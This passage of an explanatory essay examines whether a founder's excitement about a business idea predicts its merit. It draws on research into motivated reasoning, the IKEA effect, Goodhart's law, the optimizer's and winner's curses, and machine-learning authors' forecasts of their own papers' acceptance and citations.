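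In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, one at a time, and stopping once they had reached a firm conclusion. Most of the information was unfavorable. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, whereas people who liked him kept going in search of something good.

Stopping early can mislead even someone who reads every piece of evidence fairly. Suppose only 40% of hospital managers are interested in the nurse's product. If she always interviews nine, there is a 27% chance that most of them will be interested. If she instead stops as soon as interested managers outnumber uninterested ones, or after nine interviews if that never happens, the chance that she can truthfully say "most of the managers I spoke to were interested" rises to 59%. In 40% of cases she stops after one interview,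 because the first manager liked the idea.

If a founder also reported the number of replies she got, a listener could see how little evidence there was. "One out of one" is weak support for any claim about hospitals. But when she tells her friends about the company, she is more likely to say that managers love it.

### Writing the conclusion first

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an argument whose conclusion is written before its evidence. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to be the one with the diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out those that favour box A. A curious person instead lists all the signs, then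 works out a probability from them.

The two sheets might look much the same, and everything on the arguer's sheet might be true. But once he had written the last line, nothing he added above it could make it more accurate. He would have written the same line if the diamond had been in box A. Under the odds rule given earlier, his conclusion should leave the odds unchanged, because he was equally likely to reach it whether it was true or false. The individual signs may still be informative, but a reader needs to know which ones he left out.

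A business plan is often like the arguer's sheet. If the nurse decides in the shower to start the company and then writes twenty pages of reasons, the length of the plan mainly reflects her diligence, because she would have written twenty pages for a bad idea too.

Kunda describes a study similar to the thought experiment in Yudkowsky's essay. People had to estimate the probability that a car was green, and were told the base rate, meaning how likely a car was to be green in general, along with other information. People usually ignore base rates in such problems. When the researchers asked them to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, who would want the car to be some other colour, they used the base rate, and gave much lower estimates when it was low. They evidently already knew how to use base rates but needed a reason to do it. Wanting a certain answer improved their reasoning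 here, but it would usually make a founder's reasoning worse, because she would not want to bring up the base rate for new companies.

### Why people become attached to their own ideas

A person who has thought of a plan herself has extra reasons to want it to be good, including the work she has put in. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) named the IKEA effect after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. In one of their experiments, people folded origami frogs and cranes and then bid an average of 23 cents for what they had made. Other people bid 5 cents for the same amateurish objects and 27 cents for origami that experts had folded.

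Paying more for something one has made can be reasonable, since it may have sentimental value. But the makers also wrongly expected other people to value their work as highly as they did. That error matters more for a founder, because her income depends on what strangers will pay.

Effort did not raise the value when people built something and then took it apart, or when they failed to finish. So the effect may be strongest after a founder has completed something, such as a working prototype or a handsome set of slides, even if no customer has seen it. Participants in the experiments spent only minutes on boxes, origami and Lego, so the effect may not be the same size for a company that has taken two years.

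The plan may also become part of how the nurse sees herself. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is more likely the more central a belief is to a person's identity. In their example, a coffee drinker may resist news that coffee is unhealthy because she enjoys it, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. If the nurse has begun to introduce herself as a founder, her identity would give her a reason to resist bad news about hospital budgets, in addition to her financial one. It isn't settled whether identity has to be involved, since some research has found similar biases in simple learning tasks unrelated to the self.

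A person's sense of owning an idea, the effort she has put into it and how much she identifies with it all grow with time, whether the idea is good or bad. If these add to her excitement, a plan she has worked on for a year will excite her more than it did at first, even if she has learned nothing in its favour.

### The prior-belief objection

Most of these experiments are hard to interpret because people usually already believe what they want to be true. Supporters of capital punishment, for example, both want it to deter murder and believe that it does. Someone who has good reason to believe a claim should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist should suspect her thermometer if it shows water boiling at 60°C in her kitchen. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard designs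 often cannot show that motivation caused the bias. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly judge the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change "not so clear".

A calculation shows how much prior belief can explain. Suppose half of all consultants' reports are sound and always right, and the other half are worthless and come out positive or negative at random. Two people with no stake in the nurse's company read a report concluding that hospitals won't buy her software. Beforehand, one put the chance that they would at 90%, and the other put it at 20%.

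The first reader thinks a sound report would have been negative only 10% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time, so she should conclude that this report has a 17% chance of being sound. The second reader thinks a sound report would have been negative 80% of the time, which makes the chance 62%. They disagree sharply about the report's quality even though neither prefers a particular answer. Both also become less confident that hospitals will buy, with the first reader's belief falling from 90% to 75% and the second's from 20% to 8%. This pattern is close to the part of the capital punishment findings that has held up best.

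Edwards and Smith (1996) explained extra scrutiny as an effect of what people already believe. McKenna and Dunning (2024) also moved away from a popular motivational explanation, that people with more statistical skill use it selectively to protect their politics. In the first two of their three studies, which together had 2,799 participants, people did interpret data on gun control more accurately when the data suited their politics, but McKenna and Dunning explained this differently. Researchers disagree about the cause of the basic pattern, but few doubt the pattern itself, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats it as well established.

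### Experiments that escape the objection

The capital punishment experiment cannot separate what students wanted to be true from what they already believed, because the researchers chose them for their existing beliefs. The saliva test separates the two better, since people were given their instructions at random and the instructions could not have changed their health. But most healthy people expect to be healthy, so a strip that seemed to show a deficiency was surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is sensible to wait longer to confirm a surprising result.

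Dawson, Gilovich and Regan's first experiment has a milder version of the same weakness. A student who expected to live a long time may have found it hard to believe a rule that implied an early death, and earlier studies had found that people solve the card puzzle more often when they suspect that the rule is false. The weakness is milder because few students can have had firm opinions about changeable emotions and early death among monks.

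Kunda tried to rule out prior beliefs as an explanation in a 1987 experiment. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, whereas men showed no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. If men and women started with similar beliefs about caffeine, those beliefs can't explain why only the women at risk were sceptical. But their beliefs may have differed, since Kunda could not assign people's caffeine habits.

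In an experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda, people had to decide how many athletic contests they would want to watch before predicting the final rankings. Some were led to expect that watching each contest would take a lot of effort, and others that it would take little. Only those who expected a lot of effort believed that several contests taken together predicted the rankings better than one. The only wish involved was to avoid work, and this belief suited it, because if accuracy rises steeply with each contest, a few are enough. This is the clearest case in which prior beliefs can't account for the result, since the effort of watching a contest has no bearing on how predictable athletes are. Kunda notes, however, that the prospect of hard work may have made people think more carefully rather than more selectively. A founder who dreads phoning strangers could similarly convince herself that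 a few customer interviews are enough.

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, addressed the objection in four studies with 4,010 people. Participants said what they believed about a policy and whether they supported it, then judged the quality of a study of that policy. Some knew the study's results and others didn't. If people rate a method differently once they know the results, the method alone can't explain the difference. Hutmacher and colleagues report that beliefs and desires both contributed to the bias, but add that measuring the two separately may not fully disentangle them, because each may influence the other.

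*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) models how both could work together. In this model, a person first combines her prior beliefs with the evidence by Bayes' theorem, then weighs what she would gain or lose by holding each belief. Both stages are unconscious, and the belief with the higher expected value becomes her conscious one. Suppose the nurse's evidence gives her company a 30% chance of being good. Believing in it is worth 10 to her if it is good and 4 if it is bad, because she will at least have had a hopeful year. Disbelieving is worth 0 if it is good and 5 if it is bad. Believing then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and disbelieving has one of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so she believes in it.

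Rigoli presents this as a theory and doesn't claim to have settled how much motivation matters, but the model implies a test that would settle it. If desire plays a part, changing what the nurse stands to gain should change what she believes, even when her information stays the same, whereas it should have no effect if only prior beliefs matter. The athletics experiment is a test of this kind, and its result favours a role for desire.

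The prior-belief account justifies a founder's scepticism towards bad news only if she had good grounds for her original confidence. Hutmacher and colleagues make the same point about political beliefs, which people form partly by choosing whom to trust. Suppose excitement made the nurse 90% sure of her market, but she reasoned faultlessly from then on. A negative report could still leave her 75% sure. If she had started from a base rate of 10%, the same report would have left her less than 4% sure.

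None of these experiments followed people deciding whether to pursue their own plans. They support the claim that wishes can distort judgement, but they don't measure how many more bad ideas a person finds exciting because she wants one to work.

### A community that suspects itself

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021), a member who writes as Linch criticized the movement's own plans as prone to motivated reasoning. Members have to rely heavily on estimates of how much good a project will do, seldom get clear feedback on whether those estimates were right, and have strong reasons to hope that their chosen work is valuable. Kunda's account predicts motivated reasoning under these conditions.

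Linch concedes that the theoretical case is stronger than the evidence for it. This is partly because the lack of clear results that would let biased estimates survive also makes the bias hard to show. Readers also can't use this type of argument to identify which projects people have overrated, because it would apply equally to a charity whose staff hoped their estimates were accurate and were right.

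People can also use motivated reasoning to judge the charge of motivated reasoning. Someone who already dislikes the movement can accept Linch's essay by asking only whether she can believe it. A member who has given up a career for the cause may ask instead whether she must believe it, and decide that she need not because the essay has more theory than data.

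## What happens when ideas are chosen because they excite

Suppose the nurse has kept her wishes from influencing her excitement as well as anyone can. She can still go wrong by using that excitement to choose among ideas. The fourth premise is that choosing an idea because it is exciting doesn't break the link between excitement and merit.

Excitement may become a worse guide to quality when ideas are chosen for it, a problem known in economics as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Excitement becomes a target as soon as someone uses it to decide which idea to pursue.

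### Four ways the link can fail

Goodhart's law covers several processes, which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant sorted into four types. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more fully.

The regressional Goodhart effect occurs whenever a measure is imprecise. If a person's excitement about an idea reflects its merit plus some error, the idea that excites her most probably has both high merit and a large error in its favour, so she probably overestimates it.

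In the extremal type, a relationship that holds among ordinary cases fails among extraordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is faster than it can handle. The nurse has had dozens of small ideas about rosters, all for a single ward, and the ones that excited her most have usually worked best. A plan to run staffing for every hospital in the country excites her far more, but much of the extra excitement comes from the size of the potential reward, which also attracts stronger competitors. William James's experience with nitrous oxide is more extreme. The gas caused his overwhelming sense of insight, so whatever he had learned from ordinary insights did not apply.

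The causal type occurs when someone changes the measure directly. A teacher can raise marks by altering the register, without teaching anybody anything. A founder can likewise raise her own excitement by imagining the magazine profile or spending a weekend on the logo. The nurse's excitement was informative because her knowledge of hospital wards shaped both the idea and her reaction to it, but that knowledge plays no part in excitement about a logo. The idea has improved if she is more excited this week because she has found a way to prevent clashes between night shifts, but not if she is more excited because she told the story well at dinner. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that in machine learning, too, ignoring causal structure can make a measure stop tracking its goal.

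Other people cause the adversarial type. A friend who wants the nurse as a co-founder, and knows how strongly she feels about understaffed wards, can present any proposal as a cure for understaffing. More of his bad proposals will then excite her, so her excitement becomes weaker evidence that a proposal is good. Rewards can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An employer who gives prizes for exciting proposals will receive proposals written to excite, and investors who favour visible passion give founders a reason to display it.

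### The most exciting of twenty ideas

The regressional type is simple enough to work out exactly. Let V be an idea's merit, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that about one idea in six scores above 1. Let E be the nurse's excitement, expressed as a score on the same scale, and suppose that

E = V + error

where the error is also normal, has mean 0 and variance 3, and is unrelated to merit. Her excitement is then noisy but unbiased, because over many ideas with a merit of 1 it averages 1.

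The variances of unrelated quantities add, so E has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The covariance of E and V is 1, because merit is all that they share. Their correlation is therefore 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5, and the best estimate of merit from excitement is

expected V given E = (covariance ÷ variance of E) × E = E ÷ 4

On average, the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The most exciting of 20 ideas will therefore have an average excitement score of about 3.7, and its expected merit is a quarter of that, or about 0.9. If the nurse treats the excitement score as the idea's merit, she will overrate the idea by about 2.8 on average. But an idea picked at random has an expected merit of 0, so she still gains about 0.9 on average by choosing the most exciting one. Her chance of choosing a worse-than-average idea falls from 50%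 to about 15%.

| Number of ideas | Excitement about the most exciting one | Its expected merit | Amount by which she overrates it | Expected merit of the truly best idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between excitement and merit, having more ideas to choose from helps, but each extra point of expected merit comes with three extra points of overrating. Choosing by excitement captures half of what a perfect judge would gain. The real share may be lower, since the strength of people's insights in the brick experiment had a correlation of only 0.16 with the judges' scores. If excitement about companies predicted merit no better than that, the most exciting of 20 ideas would have an expected merit of 0.3.

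If the nurse wants an idea to work on in the evenings and knows only how much each of the twenty excites her, she should choose the most exciting one. Resigning from the hospital is a different decision, because she must also compare the idea with her job. Suppose that leaving makes sense only for an idea with a merit of at least 2. The idea's expected merit is 0.9, despite her excitement of 3.7, and it has only about a one in eight chance of reaching 2.

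She should also discount the gap in excitement between her favourite and the runner-up. On average, the runner-up scores about 2.8, which is 0.9 below the favourite, but its expected merit is only 0.2 lower. The favourite is better than the runner-up about 57% of the time. If the runner-up takes much less time or money to try, she gives up little by starting with it.

This is regression to the mean, and it applies to dull ideas as well. An idea with an excitement score of −3.7 has an expected merit of −0.9, so it is probably poor but much better than it feels. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Eric Neyman gives the example of a government that tests two thousand health treatments in trials whose random error is as large as the real differences between treatments. If a treatment scores 4, the best guess of its true quality is 2. Neyman points out that every score should be halved,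 not just the highest, although the highest loses the most points.

### The optimizer's curse

People who estimate carefully and have no feelings about the options face the same problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options without bias and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option will be worth less than its estimate.

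The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. Because that second estimate is right on average, the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value. The chosen option's true value can't be higher than the best option's, so the winning estimate is also, on average, at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error in the estimates with three options, and 1.54 with ten. The curse weakens when the options differ in value, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the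 analyst in this example picks the best option 73% of the time.

They also show that the curse is weaker when the errors in the estimates are positively correlated. A good mood that raises every idea's rating equally doesn't change which one wins. But if the nurse thinks of her ideas on twenty different evenings and rates each one on the spot, the winner may be the idea she had on the evening she was in the best mood. She would compare them more fairly by rating them all in one sitting.

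Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse concerns the forecast and doesn't mean the choice was bad. People seem not to allow for it. In the four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if they were unaware of the link between error and choice, and were overoptimistic about the options they chose. On this account, people overestimate the option before they choose it, so the overestimate can be explained without a wish to justify the choice afterwards. A founder's excessive optimism is therefore weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a founder who wasn't thinking wishfully would also tend to choose an idea she overrated.

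Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of options of that kind. The nurse would do this by dividing E by 4. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. The nurse doesn't know that her errors have a variance of 3, and she could find out only by comparing her past excitement with the results of many ideas, including ones she never tried.

The nurse can also avoid using the same evidence to choose an idea and to judge it. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe companies that use one online experiment both to pick a product change and to estimate its effect, which makes the estimate too high. A new experiment on the chosen change would not have this bias. If the nurse picks an idea because it excites her, she should check it against evidence whose errors are unrelated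 to the errors in her excitement. Asking herself the next morning whether she is still excited will repeat most of the original error.

### The most excited of twenty people

The same effect arises when many people judge one idea and only the most enthusiastic person acts on it. The best-known example is the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth tends to win and pay too much, even if the bidders' estimates are right on average.

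Suppose twenty nurses in different cities independently think of the same scheduling company, and its merit is −1. If their errors have the variance of 3 used above, the most excited nurse will have a score of about 2.2. She is also the most likely to quit her job to start the company. When one person chooses among twenty ideas, the idea with the highest score tends to have more merit as well as more error. Here all twenty nurses are judging the same idea, so the most excited one differs from the others only in her error.

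That conclusion depends on the nurses having equally good information. If one of them has worked in a hospital's purchasing department, her confidence may reflect something the others don't know. Graham's condition, that an excited person should be able to say precisely what everyone else is overlooking, helps distinguish the nurse who knows more from the one with the largest error.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply this reasoning to people who want to benefit everyone. Each person can start a project alone and does so if she estimates that its value to the world is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of starting the project. With four people, the chance that at least one starts it is about 50%, and with twenty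 it is about 97%. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, but the highest estimate, rather than the average, determines whether the project starts.

Their examples include Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same, but one person's decision was enough for the rabbits to spread and destroy large areas of farmland.

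A rational person in this position should suppose that she is the most optimistic of the group and estimate the project's value on that basis. Skilled bidders lower their bids for the same reason. In an example where both merit and error have a variance of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a person should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. The winner's curse describes the nurse's situation better than the unilateralist's curse does, because her company would mainly put her own savings at risk. The unilateralist's curse matters more to a researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous result.

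Errors of this kind can also produce too many new companies. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia model people who judge business opportunities imperfectly and show that too many can enter a market even if all of them are underconfident. The people who underrate an opportunity stay out, so their errors don't offset those of the people who enter. As INSEAD Knowledge puts it, founders can be right on average and still be too confident about the businesses they start. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) finds a similar result for rational people who start with different beliefs, because each tends to choose the action whose chances of success they overestimate.

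Looking at other people's results may not correct the error. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, models investors who look up past projects that gave the same signal as the one they are considering, and invest if those projects earned enough on average. But the records cover only projects that somebody carried out, often because that person had a different, favourable signal, so the investors stay overoptimistic and invest too much. If the nurse asks how companies that sound as exciting as hers have done, she will hear about the ones whose founders had enough other encouragement to go ahead.

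### When stronger excitement is weaker evidence

In the twenty-idea example, more excitement always means more expected merit because of the assumption that her errors are normally distributed with a fixed variance. In another of Neyman's examples, half the trials are precise and half are very noisy, and the reader can't tell which are which. The same calculation applies to a person whose moods vary.

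Suppose the nurse's error has a standard deviation of 1 on half her days and 3 on the other half, perhaps after an inspiring conference, and she doesn't know which kind of day it is. The treatment's expected merit is then 0.64 if her excitement score is 2.5, but only 0.53 if it is 4. A score of 4 is so rare on a steady day that there is a 92% chance she is having a volatile one, when expected merit is only a tenth of the score. Expected merit starts to rise again at still higher scores. In Neyman's more realistic version, where the amount of noise varies continuously, expected merit peaks at a score of about 2.8 and never rises again.

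A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Heights have light tails, so if two strangers' heights add up to more than four metres, both are probably tall. Fortunes have heavy tails, so if two strangers' fortunes add up to a billion pounds, one of them probably has nearly all of it. An excitement score is also a sum, of merit and error. An extremely high score usually contains a good deal of each if both have light tails, but is nearly all error if error has a much heavier tail than merit.

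Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that if error and merit are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail, mild selection still helps, but as selection becomes more extreme, the expected merit of the chosen option falls back to that of an option picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when merit has an upper limit and large errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Under their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting a smaller share than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

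Excitement could well have heavy-tailed errors as a measure of an idea's quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that feedback loops can create such errors, and Yudkowsky's affective death spiral is a feedback loop of this kind. Most of a person's errors would then be modest, but a few would be enormous, and many of the ideas she finds most exciting would be ones she had badly misjudged.

The conclusion can reverse if merit also has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when merit has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the extreme. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* similarly argues that if the best charitable project is ten standard deviations above the mean, ordinary error will barely affect the estimate of its quality. Company revenues are also uneven, with a few firms earning thousands of times as much as most. But excitement is only a reliable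 guide in these cases if it keeps rising in proportion to merit. A company that would earn a thousand times as much can't make its founder a thousand times as excited, so her excitement may not distinguish an enormous success from a good one.

These results all depend on how error relates to merit. A critical comment on Thomas and Kwa's essay argues that the two are unlikely to be independent, because a measure usually fails by behaving differently in unfamiliar conditions. This is the extremal type again, and it fits the finding that financial analysts judged familiar stocks more sensibly than unfamiliar ones. Nobody seems to have measured the tails of people's errors about their own plans, so the nurse can't use the mathematics to work out a safe level of excitement. It does give her a reason to be suspicious if she has never lost sleep over an idea before. She should ask what was unusual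 about both the idea and that week.

### Whether regression counts as Goodhart's law

Some people think the regressional type doesn't belong under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* uses Garrabrant's example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest person probably won't be the best player, because height is only one part of ability. But if taller people are still better on average all the way up the scale, using height for selection doesn't make it a worse measure than it was before. On this view, the law should cover only failures beyond those expected from an imperfect correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their four types don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

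In the twenty-idea example, the objection is right about the rule for estimating merit. An extra point of excitement raises the estimate by a quarter of a point, both among the most exciting ideas and among the rest. However, the correlation between excitement and merit falls from 0.5 across all her ideas to about 0.21 among the most exciting 5%, because those ideas differ little in excitement but still differ a lot in merit.

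When a founder who has pursued only her most exciting ideas looks back on her career, she will see little connection between how excited she was about each idea and how it turned out. She may conclude that excitement doesn't predict an idea's quality, even though it helped her choose those ideas over worse ones.

The name given to the problem matters because it affects what she does next. If regression is the only problem, she should keep choosing the most exciting idea and lower her forecast. If her excitement comes from a conference, a logo or a friend's salesmanship, lowering every forecast by the same proportion won't help, because the wrong idea may still be at the top of the list. She needs to remove that influence or judge the ideas some other way. But if she hears only that a measure stops working once it becomes a target, she may stop using her excitement even where regression is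 the only problem. With twenty ideas and no other information, she would then be picking at random and would lose the 0.9.

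## How well people in research and the arts predict which ideas succeed

The twenty-idea example assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the nurse's excitement and the merit of her ideas. To find the real figure, researchers need people to judge many ideas in advance, and then have to wait for the results. This is easier in science and the arts than in business, because a scientist or performer produces far more works than a founder produces companies. In most of the studies, though, people judged how good a work was or how well it would do, rather than reporting how excited they were.

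### Authors' forecasts of acceptance

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the largest. In 2021, it received 9,034 papers and accepted 25.8% of them after peer review. For *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors, a few days after the submission deadline, to estimate the chance that the conference would accept each of their papers. The median of the 9,907 forecasts was 70%.

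The authors read in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Even so, about half their forecasts were 75% or higher, and more than one in twenty were 100%.

Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between it and the result, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 25% for every paper would average about 0.19, and someone who answered 50% would average 0.25. Male authors averaged 0.40, female authors 0.44, and authors whom the conference had invited to supervise the reviewing 0.33. All of these groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

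Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers or co-authors, although the survey promised confidentiality. Authors also gave forecasts for only about a quarter of the possible author-paper pairs. But 27% of the forecasts were for papers the conference later accepted, so the authors who answered did not have unusually good or bad papers.

The same authors did better at comparing their own papers. The survey asked anyone with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

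The conference's own decisions were inconsistent, so even experts would have had trouble predicting them. In the same year, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Suppose someone used the second committee's decisions to predict which of two papers the first had accepted, and tossed a coin whenever the second committee had accepted both or rejected both. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, this method would be correct about 70% of the time. The second committee's detailed scores would probably predict better than its decisions alone, but the authors' score of 66% was not far below that of a panel of experts.

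Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be impossible. If so, some of what looks like poor judgement by authors is disagreement about what makes a paper good.

### Bad forecasts and good rankings from the same people

The authors' forecasts were worse than a constant 50%, yet they could rank their papers nearly as well as a committee could. In the terms used earlier, they were badly calibrated but had some discrimination. An example with two authors shows how this can happen.

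| Author | Paper | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful author | First | 90% | Accepted |
| Cheerful author | Second | 80% | Rejected |
| Cautious author | First | 60% | Accepted |
| Cautious author | Second | 50% | Rejected |

Both authors rank their own papers correctly, but their forecasts average 70% and only half the papers get in. If a stranger sorts the four papers into high and low forecasts, each half contains one acceptance, so the high forecasts look worthless. This is because the two halves differ only in that one author is more optimistic than the other. Comparing each author's papers only with each other removes that difference.

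The real forecasts had a similar pattern. They matched acceptance rates well up to about 35%, but above that they had no correlation with acceptance. Yet when Rastogi and colleagues ranked each author's papers by that author's forecasts, the rankings agreed with the acceptance decisions about as often as the authors' rankings by scientific contribution did.

If twenty founders each tell an investor they are 90% sure their idea will succeed, the investor learns little about which of them to back. But if one founder is 90% sure of one idea and 70% sure of another, the difference may well indicate which is more likely to succeed, even if neither has more than a one in ten chance.

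### Authors' favourites and later citations

The number of later papers that cite a work depends on many more people than its acceptance, which depends on what a few reviewers think. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, used citations to test how well authors at ICML 2023 judged their own papers. Immediately after the deadline, 1,342 authors ranked their submissions, 2,592 papers in total, by perceived quality. The researchers then counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024 for the 1,527 papers they could match reliably to a citation database.

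For each author, they compared the paper ranked highest with the paper ranked lowest. They did the same with the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest, both before and after authors replied to the reviews. The table shows average citations separately for accepted and rejected papers.

| Papers sorted by | Accepted, highest | Accepted, lowest | Rejected, highest | Rejected, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
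| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' final scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Reviewers' first scores | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Papers that authors ranked highest had about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. The difference was statistically significant for the authors' rankings but not for either set of review scores. Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do.

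Among accepted papers, that conclusion depends heavily on one paper, which received 979 citations, the most in the study. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a lower final score than the authors' other submissions, so it raises the average for both the authors' favourites and the papers reviewers liked least. If it counts once among the 280 authors in this comparison, leaving it out would shrink the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and widen the gap for final review scores from 7.9 to about 11, putting reviewers slightly ahead.

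Authors' rankings and reviewers' final scores also seem to predict citations about equally well for less extreme papers. Among accepted papers, the most-cited quarter of those that authors ranked highest had at least 21 citations, compared with at least 15 for those they ranked lowest. The figures were the same for the papers that reviewers scored highest and lowest. Someone hoping to find the rare extraordinary paper might still prefer the authors' rankings, since authors picked out the biggest success and reviewers missed it, but that was only one paper.

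The comparison is also unfair to reviewers, because the conference had already used their scores to choose which papers to accept. A measure correlates less strongly with merit among cases selected for scoring well on it (see the previous section). The conference did not use the authors' rankings to select papers, so selection did not weaken their correlation with merit in this way.

The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers, where their favourites had about six more citations on average than the papers they ranked lowest. The gap was about one citation when papers were ranked by reviewers' scores, whether first or final. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may score papers less carefully when the papers fall below the standard for acceptance.

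Averages also overstate how well authors judged a typical paper. Among accepted papers, the median was eight citations for those their authors ranked highest and six for those they ranked lowest. The gap was widest for papers with more than 35 citations, which made up about 17% of favourites and 7% of the papers ranked lowest. Papers with more than 35 citations were about 1.5 times as likely to be an author's favourite as other papers. By the odds rule, an author's top ranking would therefore raise a 10% chance of merit to about 14%.

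### Other reasons a favourite might do well

If a researcher gives more talks about her favourite paper, improves its code or follows it up with another project, the paper may gain citations because she favoured it. Su and colleagues checked several versions of this explanation. The average dates on which high-ranked and low-ranked papers appeared online were only four days apart, and the gap in citations remained when the researchers excluded self-citations.

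They also found that favourites were already ahead in the first two months after the conference opened. They argue that publicity at the conference can't explain this, because new papers take months to appear. But more than half the papers were online before their authors received reviews in the spring, which gave those authors months to promote their favourites before the count began. More than a quarter were online before the submission deadline, so some authors may have ranked a paper first because colleagues were already talking about it. The researchers also found that favourites had more than twice as many stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but promotion can increase stars too.

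Some evidence doesn't depend on promotion. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) describes a test in which researchers picked one reviewer's score for each paper at random and adjusted it to fit the author's ranking of their own papers. The adjustment brought the scores closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for authors with only two submissions, the average squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17. The reviewers did not know the rankings, so the authors must have noticed something about their papers that the other reviewers also noticed.

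Even so, ranking finished papers is easier than ranking plans, because by the deadline the authors knew whether their experiments had worked. The nurse's task would be similar if she had already run three scheduling companies for two years and only had to predict which would grow fastest.

### Using the rankings to make decisions

In 2023 the rankings had no effect on which papers ICML accepted. For 2026 the conference decided to use them, through the Isotonic Mechanism. This mechanism changes the review scores as little as possible while making them agree with the author's ranking. Suppose reviewers give an author's four papers average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

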